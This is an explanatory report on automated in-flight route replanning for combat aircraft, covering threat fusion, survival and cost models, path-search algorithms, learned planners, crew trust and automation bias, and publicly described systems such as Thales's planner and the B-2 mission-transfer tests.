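# Automated route replanning in combat aircraft, and when aircrew can trust the plans it makes

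## What is in-flight route replanning, and what must the crew decide?

In-flight route replanning means changing an aircraft's planned route after take-off because something the plan relied on no longer holds. Airliners do it because of weather, and combat aircraft also do it because of air defences that were unknown at take-off. Such a defence, typically a missile battery with its radar, is called a pop-up threat.

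Some combat aircraft carry a route replanner, software that computes a new route in flight when the situation changes. It usually does this after a threat update, which is new information about an enemy air defence from the aircraft's own sensors or a radio data link. The software displays a proposed route, and the crew accept, change or reject it. They may have only seconds to decide, far too little time to redo the calculation. It is hard to know when a crew with so little time should rely on the plan.

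### What a strike plan contains

A strike plan has many parts that depend on one another, so changing one tends to affect others. Menner (1997), in *The Navy's Tactical Aircraft Strike Planning Process*, described how teams aboard American aircraft carriers built such plans in the mid-1990s. They usually received their orders 12 to 18 hours before launch. Their planning computers are long out of date, but the parts of a plan are still recognisable.

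The route is a chain of waypoints, which are fixed points joined by straight legs. A US patent, *Threat avoidance system and method for aircraft*, describes routing the legs around known threats so that none can detect the aircraft. Each waypoint can carry an altitude and an arrival time. The time over the target matters most, because it keeps aircraft clear of each other's bomb fragments and brings them in while other aircraft are jamming the defences. The fuel plan covers the whole flight, including any air refuelling, and keeps a reserve. Airspace rules separate friendly aircraft by altitude, place or time, and may close some areas altogether. The launch point is the planned position where a weapon leaves the aircraft. A guided bomb allows rather more freedom in choosing this point than an unguided one, which allows little.

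Planners also write down in advance the conditions for calling off the mission. Menner's example is the 1995 rescue of an American pilot shot down over Bosnia, where any mechanised force within 30 minutes of him meant "no go". The crew carried the plan on printed cards strapped above the knee and in a memory unit that they plugged into the aircraft.

### Replanning by hand

Menner noted that a plan must be robust to surprises such as an undetected missile site, and that crews sometimes replan in flight. In an invented example, a strike aircraft is flying at 240 metres per second, 120 kilometres short of its target, and must arrive within 30 seconds of a set time. Its warning receiver picks up a missile radar that was not in the plan. The missile's estimated reach begins 36 kilometres ahead along the route, so the crew have 150 seconds before they enter it.

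The crew first have to place the new site on the map and judge whether the route runs through its reach or whether a ridge hides them. Then they look for a way round. If the best detour they can see adds 24 kilometres, they would arrive 100 seconds late at the old speed and miss the window. To arrive exactly on time they would have to fly at 288 metres per second, which burns more fuel per kilometre. If consumption rises from 4 to 5 kilograms per kilometre, the run to the target takes 720 kilograms instead of 480. That is 240 more than planned, and the plan had only 200 to spare above the reserve. If they arrived at the last permitted second, flying at about 272 metres per second and burning 4.7 kilograms per kilometre, they would have 3 kilograms left above the reserve.

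Few people would find this solution in their heads while flying. The crew must also check that the detour does not cross another aircraft's altitude at the wrong moment, and that the new direction of approach still leads to a usable launch point. They have to tell the rest of the strike and enter the new waypoints. Working out fuel from charts of speed, distance and altitude is slow and error-prone, and crews under pressure tend to take the first option that looks good enough.

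Software can take over four parts of this work. It can detect the conflict by checking every threat update against the stored route, and generate options using search methods that examine far more paths than a crew could consider. It can then choose among them by weighing fuel and timing against threat exposure, which is the modelled danger from air defences, added up or averaged along a route. Finally, it can load the chosen route into the navigation system. A crew that delegates only detection still makes all the decisions, but once the software also chooses the route, the crew may see a single line on a map, with no indication of the trade-offs behind it.

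Designers have two basic ways to keep the crew in charge of the final decision. The system can act only once the crew agree (consent mode), or it can act unless they object in time (veto mode).

### The planning advisor of 1988

Researchers proposed automated in-flight route replanning before computers could run it comfortably. Rockmore and Riemenschneider (1983) described a route-planning aid for air force mission planners, and the problems of moving it into the cockpit, in *Pilot Support for Mission Flight Planning Using Expert Systems*. Broadwell, Smith and colleagues (1985) reported on an airborne route planner under development at Lockheed-Georgia in *Decision Aiding For Tactical Aircraft*.

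Deutsch and Desai (1988) made a much more detailed case in *Development and Demonstration of an On-Board Mission Planner for Helicopters*, written at the Draper Laboratory for NASA. They considered nap-of-the-earth flight, in which a helicopter stays so low that hills and trees hide it. Crews flying this way are already busy avoiding obstacles and dealing with threats, so they have little attention left for fuel calculations, which is where plans most easily go wrong. An onboard advisor could continuously monitor fuel and risk and suggest a better plan when one existed. It would need a map of terrain, threats and winds, loaded before flight and updated on the way, and a list of the mission's goals with their values and permitted arrival times.

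The planner scored each candidate plan by its expected value:

U = Σ Pr(Gᵢ | plan) × Vᵢ × PFᵢ

Here Pr(Gᵢ | plan) is the probability of achieving goal i if the crew follow the plan, Vᵢ is the value someone assigned to that goal beforehand, and PFᵢ is a penalty factor for breaking mission-wide limits, such as fuel. A goal counts as achieved if the helicopter reaches the right place, inside its time window, with enough fuel and equipment left to do the job. In an invented example with no penalties, a plan with a 0.6 chance at a goal worth 10 and a 0.9 chance at one worth 4 scores 9.6. A plan that pursues only the main goal, with a 0.8 chance, scores 8, so the software would recommend the first plan. A crew who care mostly about the main target would prefer the second, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the assigned values don't match their priorities.

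Deutsch and Desai intended the danger figures for comparing routes, and warned that they might not translate easily into a chance of survival. If one route scores 40 and another 55, the crew can tell which is safer according to the model, but not whether either is safe.

The planner was meant to produce a new plan for the whole mission in about two minutes. In the invented case above, that would leave the crew 30 seconds to judge it. A separate layer of software would handle the most urgent manoeuvres, planning only the next few seconds or minutes.

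The study provides only narrow evidence. It took one year and about one person's work, and the researchers tested the software in separate pieces on a desktop Macintosh. They built the parts that generate and choose plans, but left the part that would detect a failed plan and everything the crew would use, including the pilot's display, out of scope. They built the software to reduce workload but did not measure whether it did. Thales now makes a similar promise of lower workload to helicopter and fighter pilots on its company page, *AI-based Tactical Mission Planner*.

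Deutsch and Desai also expected onboard planning to let aircraft fly with smaller fuel reserves. That would be useful, but crews rely on those reserves when a plan turns out to be wrong.

### Workload and situation awareness

Testing the promise requires a definition of workload. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* treats it as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance, so it depends on the person as well as the task. Two pilots may fly the same detour equally well, but only one may have attention left for the radio.

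Their questionnaire, NASA-TLX, asks people to rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six. In the original procedure, the rater sets the weights by choosing which scale mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs. Suppose a pilot rates a replanning task 70, 10, 90, 40, 60 and 50 out of 100 on the six scales, in that order, and chooses them 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1 times. The weighted score is 69, against a plain average of 53, mainly because the pilot rated time pressure highest and chose it most often.

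Hart and Staveland acknowledge that the scores have limits. Workload has no objective value to check them against. People rate what they remember, and each new impression soon replaces the last. Raters differ widely in the numbers they give but agree fairly well on which tasks are harder, so comparing the same pilots' scores with and without a replanner is more informative than a single score of, say, 60.

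Situation awareness is knowing what is around the aircraft, what it means and what will happen next. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, use the engineer Mica Endsley's model, which divides it into three levels called perception, comprehension and projection. For a pilot, seeing a new threat symbol is perception, realising that the missile's range covers the next leg of the route is comprehension, and expecting to enter that range in 150 seconds is projection. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so testers cannot infer good awareness from a successful flight.

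The best-known direct test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes how experimenters freeze a simulation at several points, blank the screens and ask the crew questions at all three levels of situation awareness. For example, they might ask where the new missile site is, which leg of the route it threatens, and whether the crew will still make their time over the target. The crew answer from memory, and the experimenters compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

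*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a survey of fourteen earlier reviews, found more evidence for the validity of SAGAT than for any other measure. In an analysis by Endsley, who devised SAGAT, the technique detected the expected difference between conditions 94% of the time in 64 studies that used it as intended. Evidence on whether it gives consistent results is patchy. Pilots' ratings of their own awareness mostly don't correlate with SAGAT scores and seem to reflect confidence instead.

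The distinction matters for replanning because automation can reduce awareness as well as workload. Green and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley in which operators understood their situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. A crew whose replanner makes all the choices might see every symbol on the map and still not know why the route turns left.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

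Trusting a replanner is different from relying on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. A pilot trusts the replanner if she believes it will keep her clear of missile sites, although she cannot inspect its terrain map. Reliance is behaviour, acting on what the system proposes. A pilot with serious doubts may still press "accept" because he has five seconds left and no route of his own. Another may trust the software fully but never use it because the missile is already in the air.

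Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. A well-calibrated crew would accept a plan quickly when several sensors agree on a threat's position, and check it more carefully when the position rests on one faint signal. A crew can have the right level of trust on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a replanner is right 90% of the time with good threat data and 50% of the time with poor data, and the two conditions are equally common. A crew who always expect it to be right 70% of the time are correct on average, but they trust it too little when the data is good and too much when it is poor.

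Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Roth and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which helicopter pilots tended to fly the path the software suggested even when better ones were available. Accepting a plan quickly shows bias only if the crew had time to check it and didn't. When there is no time to check and the planner is usually reliable, accepting its plan may be the crew's best choice.

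### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can accept a bad route or reject a good one. For example, they might accept a detour that passes within reach of a second missile site, which the software had no report of but a glance at the warning receiver would have revealed. Or they might reject a sound route because it looks odd, perhaps because it turns towards the threat to get behind a ridge, and fly a worse one of their own. Lee and See use the established terms misuse, for unwarranted reliance on automation, and disuse, for rejecting its capabilities.

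Whether a route is bad depends on what else the crew could fly in the time left. A flawed proposal may still be better than the old route, which now leads into a missile's range. Rejecting the proposal or taking longer to decide also carries risk, because at 240 metres per second the aircraft flies 2.4 kilometres closer to the threat during ten seconds of checking.

The 1988 planner made the same two errors internally because it screened candidate plans with a quick approximation, which accepted some plans that broke the limits and rejected some that met them. Deutsch and Desai found the wrongly accepted plans easy to catch, since the software could recheck the few that became the new best plan. They called the wrong rejections "more insidious" and could only make them rarer, by loosening the limits at the first screening. Aircrew may similarly discover that a route is bad as they fly it,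 but they may never learn that a route they turned down was good, because nobody flies it. Counting wrong rejections usually takes a simulator, where the experimenter knows in advance which routes are sound.

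## How does software turn a threat report into a new route?

A route replanner handles a threat update in a fixed sequence. It merges the new report with the information it already holds, then checks the current route for conflicts. If it finds one, it searches for alternatives. Before displaying a proposed route, it checks that the route meets limits on time, fuel and airspace and that the aircraft can still reach a launch point. TIMMS, a German prototype mission management system that pilots tried in a simulator, divided this work among three functions. Situation analysis combined the threat information, conflict detection checked the plan against it, and a mission planner worked out the new route.

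Its forerunner, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), served transport crews flying low over hostile territory. Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, describe how sensors and data links fed a central data store, from which the other parts of the system got their information about the situation. Sharing one store keeps the parts consistent. But if it has a missile site in the wrong place, the conflict test, the search and the final checks all use that location, and none of them can reveal the mistake.

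### Building the threat model

A single report rarely contains everything the planner needs. A warning receiver may identify the type of radar and its direction but give only a rough distance. A data-link report may give a more accurate position, but one that is several minutes old. Situation-analysis software has to determine whether the two describe the same site and, if so, estimate its position.

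The textbook method for merging two reports gives more weight to the more accurate one. Suppose the receiver places a site 10 kilometres ahead with a typical error of 4 kilometres, and the data link places it 15 kilometres ahead with a typical error of 2 kilometres. Each report is weighted by the inverse square of its error, so the data link's counts four times as much. The merged position is 14 kilometres ahead, with a typical error of about 1.8 kilometres, smaller than either report's. This result is valid only if both reports concern the same site. If there are two sites, the software merges them into one, possibly where neither stands, with a misleadingly small error.

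The software then scores the danger of each patch of the map by combining each site's assumed reach with terrain data, since hills block radar. In *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems (UASs)*, Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026) planned drone routes on such a map, where each cell held the probability of losing a drone that crossed it. They generated the map artificially, assumed it was accurate, and noted that little has been published on making such maps for defended areas. Making one is hard partly because radars and missile launchers can both move, and while radars can be detected when they transmit, launchers can stay silent.

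### Testing the current route

The simplest test for a conflict is whether any remaining leg crosses an area where the new site could detect the aircraft. In the patent *Threat avoidance system and method for aircraft*, which came out of US Air Force contract work in the 1990s, the software typically located the threat and calculated this area in under 200 milliseconds. Earlier systems turned the aircraft onto a preset evasive heading first and did the calculation during the turn, so they sometimes left a route that had no conflict. The patented method turns the aircraft only if there is a conflict. If the conflict is far enough ahead, the software also checks whether flying lower would remove the conflict, in which case the crew can keep their route.

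CAMA used a broader test. It compared the whole situation with the mission's goals, so a change to the exit corridor could also lead to a new plan.

A yes-or-no test treats a route that clips the edge of a defended area for ten seconds the same as one that spends ten minutes inside it. The software needs to measure the risk of each route to tell them apart.

### Survival along a route

The usual measure starts from a hazard rate, which is the chance per minute that the defences hit an aircraft they have not hit so far. If the aircraft spends tᵢ minutes in a part of the route with hazard rate hᵢ, its modelled chance of surviving the whole route is:

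S = exp(−Σ hᵢ × tᵢ)

In an invented example, the software compares two routes. Route A is direct and has a hazard of 0.02 a minute for 10 minutes, which adds up to 0.20 and gives an S of 0.82. Route B is a detour with a hazard of 0.005 a minute for 16 minutes, which adds up to 0.08 and gives an S of 0.92. The software therefore recommends Route B.

The formula uses an exponential because the chances of surviving each minute multiply. At a risk of 0.02 a minute, about 98% of aircraft survive each minute, and 0.98 to the tenth power is also about 0.82. Adding the risks gives nearly the same answer when they are small but fails when they are large. Twelve minutes at 0.1 a minute would add up to a 120% chance of being hit, whereas the formula gives a 30% chance of survival.

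The formula assumes that the danger in one place doesn't depend on how the aircraft got there. Erlandsson and Niklasson dropped this assumption in *Comparing Air Mission Routes from a Combat Survival Perspective* (2013). In their model, an aircraft is always in one of five states: undetected, detected, tracked, engaged or hit. The rates of moving between states depend on whether the aircraft is outside all coverage, within reach of a sensor or within reach of a weapon. The model updates the probability of each state as the aircraft moves along the route.

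One example compares two routes through an invented set of defences. Route 1 crossed slightly more of a weapon's area than Route 2, but the aircraft was more likely to survive it (96.0% against 95.6%), because on Route 2 the defences were more likely to be tracking the aircraft already when it came within the weapon's reach. The example used illustrative rates, so it shows that the order of events can matter but not how much it matters against real defences. A planner that gives each leg a fixed risk will miss this effect.

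### Searching a cost map

The formula scores a route that already exists. To find a new route, the software usually covers the map with a grid of points, links each point to its neighbours and gives each link a number. If that number is the hazard rate multiplied by the minutes spent on the link, the route with the lowest total has the highest chance of survival. Finding the safest route then becomes a shortest-path problem, with hazard in place of distance.

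Dijkstra's algorithm is the classic way to find the route with the lowest total link weight. It keeps a list of the best known route to each point and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest total that it has not yet extended. Suppose the start has links to P, with weight 2, and to Q, with weight 5. P has links to Q, with weight 1, and to the target, with weight 7. Q has a link to the target with weight 2. The algorithm extends the route to P first because its total, 2, is the lowest. This lowers the total for Q from 5 to 3 and gives a first route to the target with a total of 9. Extending the route to Q then lowers the target's total to 5. No route with a lower total remains to extend, so the algorithm stops with the route through P and Q.

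A related algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star") adds an estimate of the remaining cost, so it spends less time on points that lead away from the target. If the estimate is never too high, A* still finds the lowest-cost route. The survey *The Emergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning* (2025) groups both algorithms with D*, which can repair an earlier search when part of the map changes. This suits a pop-up threat, which leaves most of the map unchanged.

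The search finds only the best route on the grid, and a finer grid takes longer to search. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Search for Flight Trajectory Planning* (Luise and Lombardi, 2025) uses A* to plan airliner routes on a three-dimensional grid. Doubling the number of points along each axis of such a grid multiplies the total by eight, and scoring routes accurately requires slow simulations of the aircraft's performance.

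### Weighing risk against time and fuel

The safest route may be far too long, so planners usually minimise a weighted cost:

J = w_R × R + w_T × T + w_F × F

R is the accumulated hazard from the survival formula, T is the time in minutes and F is the fuel in kilograms. The weights set how much of one can be traded for another. Suppose both invented routes burn 60 kilograms a minute, so A takes 600 kilograms and B takes 960. With weights of 100 on hazard, 1 on each minute and 0.01 on each kilogram, A scores 36 and B scores 33.6, and the software recommends B because its score is lower. If someone halves the weight on hazard, A scores 26 and B scores 29.6, so the recommendation changes although nothing outside the aircraft has changed. The two routes tie at a hazard weight of 80.

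These weights are hard to set because few people think in such units. At a weight of 100, one extra minute counts as much as 0.01 of accumulated hazard, which is a drop of roughly one percentage point in the chance of survival when the risk is low. A crew might well have an opinion on whether saving a minute is worth that risk.

Erlandsson and Niklasson's example is similarly sensitive to the weights. With all the weight on being hit, Route 1 was better. But the chance of being tracked at some point was about 99% on Route 1 and 91% on Route 2, and giving tracking a tenth of the weight made Route 2 better. By their figures, a twentieth would have made the routes about equal. They say tracking matters even when the aircraft survives, because it may reveal plans and capabilities and so make later missions more dangerous.

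*Military Aircraft Routing with Multi-Objective Network Optimization and Simulation* (Puustinen, 2013) describes software that combined distance, fuel and exposure to ground-based and airborne threats, weighting them by the trade-offs the user said were acceptable. It found the best route with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, and if the user disliked the result, they changed the weights and ran it again. This is a sensible way to plan before take-off, but in flight there may be no time for a second run, so the crew depend on weights that someone chose when the situation looked different.

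### Checking the limits

Some requirements are limits that the planner can't trade off against other goals. An aircraft can't cross closed airspace to save a little fuel, and arriving after the permitted time may be as bad as not arriving. Closed areas are easy to handle because the software can delete the links that cross them. Time and fuel limits are harder because both add up along the route, and a planner that checks them only at the end can miss good routes.

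Suppose a third route, C, takes 14 minutes with an accumulated hazard of 0.15, which gives a survival probability of 0.86. It is safer than A and quicker than B, but the formula above will not select it, whatever the weights. As the weight on hazard rises, the recommendation switches from A directly to B. Now suppose the aircraft must arrive within 15 minutes. Software that searches first and checks the deadline afterwards would find B, reject it as too slow and might fall back on A, with a survival probability of 0.82, even though C is safer and meets the deadline. To find C, the search has to record the time and fuel used on every partial route and keep slow, safe ones alongside quick, risky ones, which takes more memory and computing time.

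The aircraft must also be able to fly the route. Grid routes have sharp corners, but an aircraft at 240 metres per second in a level turn with 45 degrees of bank has a turning radius of about 5.9 kilometres. On a right-angle turn, it would pass about 2.4 kilometres inside the corner. If the planner had left a margin of only 2 kilometres around a missile site's range at that corner, the aircraft would fly into range. *Advanced Path Planning for Jet Fighter Aircrafts Utilizing Dynamic Threat Level Discrimination* (Yücel, 2026) reports that conventional planners still often have difficulty finding optimal routes in near real time that respect limits such as minimum turning radius.

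Puustinen added a second check, in which the software flew the chosen route through a more detailed simulation of the threats. If its results differed from those of the simplified threat model used in the search, the software adjusted the model and searched again. This catches errors caused by simplifying the threats, but not errors in their positions, because the search and the simulation use the same positions.

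### Keeping a launch point within reach

A detour can satisfy every limit described so far and still leave the aircraft without a usable launch point. Whether a point is usable often depends on the aircraft's height, speed and direction, so the planner has to check the approach as well as the position.

Software can test a fixed launch point after finding a route, or it can choose the point during the search. One textbook method for choosing it during the search uses two copies of the grid, one for the flight before release and one for the flight after it. The copies connect only at permitted launch points, so every complete route passes through one. The search then compares whole missions, including the way home. Puustinen's software also chose the launch point during the search, along with the bases at either end, and he reports that this added very little computing time.

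With this freedom, the software can propose a different launch point when the crew asked only for a way around a new missile site, even if the site is nowhere near the original launch point. If the site makes the way home from that point dangerous, a route through another launch point may now score best overall.

Sometimes no route meets all the limits. The software can report this, or it can relax a limit and propose the least bad route. A planner that handles fuel through a penalty, as Deutsch and Desai's did in 1988, can produce a route that uses part of the fuel reserve. That route looks like any other unless the display shows that it uses the reserve.

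### Proposing the route

CAMA's low-altitude planner used the threat map, the terrain and the aircraft's performance to find a route with minimum risk. Lenz and Onken report that planning took only a few seconds, after which the crew could accept, change or reject the route. Because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decide, the patented system started an immediate route change from a point a few seconds ahead of the aircraft. If the crew take longer than the planner allowed for, they need a new calculation.

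Offering a crew several different routes is difficult because the second-best route on a grid is often the best one shifted by a single point. To make their drones take different routes, Gaiewski and colleagues ran the search seven times, each time ruling out routes too similar to those already found. The same technique could give a crew real alternatives, but they would have to wait longer for them.

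### When a correct calculation gives the wrong route

Suppose the crew accept detour B, but the report put the missile site in the wrong place. The true hazard on route A is 0.005 a minute throughout. Route B takes 16 minutes and passes close to the real site, so its hazard is 0.03 a minute for 6 minutes and 0.005 a minute for the other 10.

| Route | Survival with the reported position | Survival with the true position |
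|---|---|---|
| A, 10 minutes | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| B, 16 minutes | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The recommendation reverses, although the search correctly chose B as the better route on the map it used. With a faster computer or a finer grid, the software would still have recommended the wrong route.

The crew may still have been right to accept B. If these are the only two possibilities, B has the higher expected survival as long as the chance of a misplaced report is below 40%. At a 20% chance, B averages 0.90 and A averages 0.85, so the crew would be right to take the detour, even though they would be worse off for it in one case out of five. But the figure of 0.92 would be too optimistic, because it treats the reported position as certain.

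Erlandsson and Niklasson also assumed that positions were known exactly, and said this needed further work. *Path Planning with Uncertainty for Aircraft Under Threat of Detection* (Costley, Droge and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem for radar detection. Its planner calculates how uncertainty about the aircraft's position, the radar's position and the radar's characteristics affects the estimated risk. It then adjusts the path to keep the risk below a chosen threshold, allowing for variation in the estimate. It also calculates an error budget, which shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes to that variation. If most of the variation comes from the radar's position, locating the radar more precisely will reduce it more than better navigation will. The crew can benefit from this information only if the display conveys it in time.

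A reported position can be wrong because the original measurement was poor or because the battery has moved since. If a battery can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, then 20 minutes after the report it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres by road. If the software keeps drawing it at the old position with the old margin of error, the display becomes less reliable every minute but looks the same. Showing the report's age next to each threat symbol would at least let the crew notice.

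A threat that is missing from the model is worse, because many planners treat an area with no reports as an area with no danger. This favours detours, on which the aircraft spends longer in places that nobody has checked. In the original example, if unreported sites add the same small hazard everywhere, the shorter route A becomes safer than B once that hazard exceeds 0.02 a minute. A planner can include such a background hazard, and CAMA's planner was meant to limit exposure to unknown threats as well as known ones. But someone has to choose the figure without any reports to base it on.

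The weights can also be wrong even when the map is right, like the goal values in the 1988 planner that didn't match the crew's priorities. If the weights favour a safe return while ground troops are waiting for support, the software will recommend a longer, safer route. Its survival figure will be accurate, so a crew who look only at that figure will see no reason to object.

Finally, the mission may have goals that the model leaves out. A detour may separate two aircraft that need to stay together, or take one out of radio contact when it should relay a message. Adjusting the weights cannot prevent this if the cost formula has no term for these goals. Lenz and Onken expected crews to depart from CAMA's proposals for reasons its designers had not foreseen. CAMA compared the pilot's actions with the expected actions and classified each departure as an error or as intentional. It warned the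 pilot about errors and changed its plan to fit intentional departures. The pilot therefore did not have to explain every choice, but this worked only if the classification was right. Crews often know about a goal that the model omits, so they can reject the route without checking its arithmetic.

### What learned planners change

All these planners calculate each route from the current map. A learned planner instead does most of its computation in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions in a simulation, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually adjusts itself to collect more reward. After this training, it can choose an action almost immediately.

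Le, Yang and Weintraub (2026), in *Path Planning Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, trained a neural network to steer a vehicle around circular no-go zones. At each step, the network received the vehicle's two position coordinates, its last heading and the number of steps so far, and output a new heading. Training rewarded progress towards the destination and penalised closeness to a zone, sharp turns and extra steps. The trained network was much faster than a conventional method that calculates an optimal path.

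The network didn't work from every starting point, though. The researchers started the vehicle from points across a grid and recorded those from which it reached the destination without entering the zone, which they called the feasible set. Adding a rule that pointed the vehicle past the zone at the start and improving the reward together made this set much larger. With three zones, they trained the network from a single starting point, and it then worked only from places close to the path it had learned.

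Choosing the weights is still a problem with a learned planner like this one, but the weights are now used during training. Le and colleagues chose them by hand, and when they went from one zone to three, they reworked the reward by trial and error, raising the weight on avoidance from 10 to 120. Changing a weight means retraining the network, whereas the user of a search planner can change a weight and run the search again.

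A pop-up threat poses a more basic problem, because the network's four inputs don't include the positions of the zones. It learned to avoid the zones where they were during training. A site that appeared somewhere else would require further training, or a different network that takes threat positions as inputs. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a learned planner can be fast, but little evidence about whether it can replan around a new threat.

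Luise and Lombardi combined the two methods. They trained a network on 16,000 random flights over Europe to sketch a rough route of five waypoints in about 1.5 seconds. A* then searches only a corridor around the sketch. This cut computing time by up to half, and fuel use typically stayed within 1% of the full search's result. However, the best route may lie outside the corridor. For an airliner in ordinary weather, a slightly wrong corridor probably means burning a little more fuel. Around air defences the consequences could be much worse, since the safe route may run on the other side of a defended area, entirely outside the corridor. Widening the corridor to the whole grid restores the ordinary search and its computing time.

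So a search planner finds the best route for the map it has, even if that map is wrong. A learned planner can give a poor route even with a correct map. Software can guard against poor learned routes by scoring each finished route with the survival formula, which takes far less computation than searching for one. The check would catch a learned route through a known missile site, but not one through a site missing from the map.

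## What do combat aircraft use today, and how well do machine-made plans score?

A route replanner needs current threat data, software that computes a route, and a way to load the result into the aircraft. Most systems that air forces and manufacturers have described publicly do only part of this. Some deliver threat data and leave the crew to find a way around the threats. Others load a plan that someone on the ground made, and a few would compute a plan on board. A crew who receive only a missile site's position have to judge whether it is right. If they receive a route, they also have to judge the search, weights and limits that produced it. Air forces keep many of their newest aircraft's capabilities secret, so any public list is incomplete.

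### Delivering threat data

US Air Force Special Operations Command used an AI tool of the simplest kind over Iran in 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, described the tool to a Senate committee that May, as reported in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). On the first day of the operation, Conley's staff realised that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were at serious risk. Moving Top Secret national-level intelligence into a cockpit or a drone's ground control station by hand would have taken 20 to 30 minutes. Instead, a team of nine supervised AI software that could convert the relevant data to Secret, a lower classification, and make it available in cockpits within two or three seconds.

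In the earlier invented example, the crew had 150 seconds before they came within range of a new missile site. If intelligence staff had learned of the site when the crew's warning receiver detected it, a 20-minute transfer would have delivered their report more than 17 minutes after the aircraft came within range.

This saves time only in the transfer, though. If a satellite photographed the site an hour ago, the position the crew receive is still an hour old. Lowering the classification of intelligence also usually means removing details that would reveal how it was collected. If the software removes the sensor type or the margin of error, the crew have less evidence for judging how reliable the position is.

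Conley credited the tool with improving situational awareness and did not say that it proposes routes. He also told the senators that the command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but Seck's report gives no figures. Seck lists an F-15E and an A-10 that hostile fire had brought down by then, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Iran had downed about ten MQ-9s. These losses don't show how many aircraft Iran would have hit without the tool.

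Counting the aircraft saved by warnings is difficult even with good records. Suppose 50 aircraft turned away after a warning, and each would otherwise have had a 4% chance of being hit. The warnings prevented about two hits, but a log that counted every aircraft that turned away as a success would list 50.

### Loading a plan made elsewhere

In July 2023 the US Air Force and the B-2 bomber's maker, Northrop Grumman, demonstrated a faster way to give the aircraft a new mission. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF, Northrop Test New Tech That Lets the B-2 Update Mission Parameters*, a ground station transmitted the mission, which new software loaded directly into the aircraft's computers. The system made 50 transfers over two days without manual entry. On the rest of the fleet, crews had to transfer the updates themselves.

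Northrop officials pointed out that this also removes errors from manual entry. In an invented example, the crew must enter a latitude, longitude, altitude and time for each of 12 waypoints, or 48 numbers in total. If they mistype one number in 500, there is a 9% chance of at least one error. However, entering the numbers also makes the crew look at every waypoint, which gives them a chance to notice a bad one. With direct transfer, a planner's mistake on the ground reaches the aircraft as quickly as a correct plan. The 50 transfers tested the connection and provided no evidence about the quality of the plans.

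Northrop intended to equip all 20 B-2s with the underlying software but gave no timetable. Defense Daily's *B-2 Program Says It’s Fielding Spirit Realm 1 Open Mission Systems Architecture* reports that the programme was also moving to field new software for communications and weapons. *AFLCMC continues modernization of B-2 bomber* (Duncan, 2025) describes a satellite link that will speed up the transfer of mission planning data. Army Recognition's *U.S. B-2 stealth bomber tests ACS 4.0 communication upgrade* reports that a new version of the communications suite that received the missions in 2023 had flown on a B-2 by February 2026. It is unclear whether crews now use the direct transfer on operations.

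### Computing a plan on board

Thales's Tactical Mission Planner comes closest to the route replanners described so far. Thales says it will show helicopter and fighter pilots optimised flight plans in flight that account for terrain, radars and other threats. The software works from stated intentions and priorities, such as whether the mission is high-risk, and the pilot doesn't have to deal with complicated cockpit settings.

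This is easier than choosing a weight for each unit of hazard, but the software still has to turn the words into numbers. If "high risk" allows routes with a modelled survival probability of 0.85 and the pilot has 0.95 in mind, the software can follow the instruction and still propose a route the pilot would not have chosen.

The planner uses a genetic fuzzy tree. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, so a missile site 30 kilometres away might count as "near" to a degree of 0.7 and "far" to 0.3. A rule such as "if the site is near and fuel is low, prefer a short detour" applies more strongly the truer its conditions are. The tree divides a large decision among many small groups of rules, and a genetic algorithm tunes the rules by varying the best versions and keeping the improvements.

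Thales argues that people can understand such rules much more easily than a neural network. That should help engineers and instructors, but a pilot with five seconds left won't have time to read them. The company also says it can formally verify the planner, which means proving mathematically that the planner never breaks requirements such as the aircraft's performance limits or the rules of engagement. Such a proof could rule out a turn the aircraft cannot fly, but not an error in the threat map.

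Thales's page gives no test results to support its promises. It describes the planner as under development, but it dates from April 2024 or earlier, so the work may have advanced since.

### AI that flies the aircraft

Much of the recent news about AI in fighters concerns software that manoeuvres the aircraft. In November 2026, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that the Swedish manufacturer Saab had flown its own AI agents on a Gripen E fighter. An agent controlled the aircraft in simulated combat at distances beyond the pilot's sight. Saab trains the agents over millions of simulated flight hours and says they can support a pilot or fly an unmanned aircraft alongside a piloted one. The report does not describe route replanning or give any scores.

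The US Air Force uses the X-62, a heavily modified F-16, for experiments. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an AI agent flying the X-62 completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet during eight flights in April 2026. The agent steered using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. Ryan does not report how many intercepts the agent attempted, so the success rate is unknown. In July, DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the operational fleet that had been converted for testing.

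These flights involve a different problem from route replanning. An agent chasing another aircraft chooses its next turn or climb and can correct itself moments later as new sensor data arrives, while a route replanner commits the crew to a path that may last many minutes. For this reason, Deutsch and Desai's 1988 design gave the two jobs to separate layers of software. The intercepts are good evidence that AI can steer a jet using real sensor data, but not that it would choose a sound route past several missile sites.

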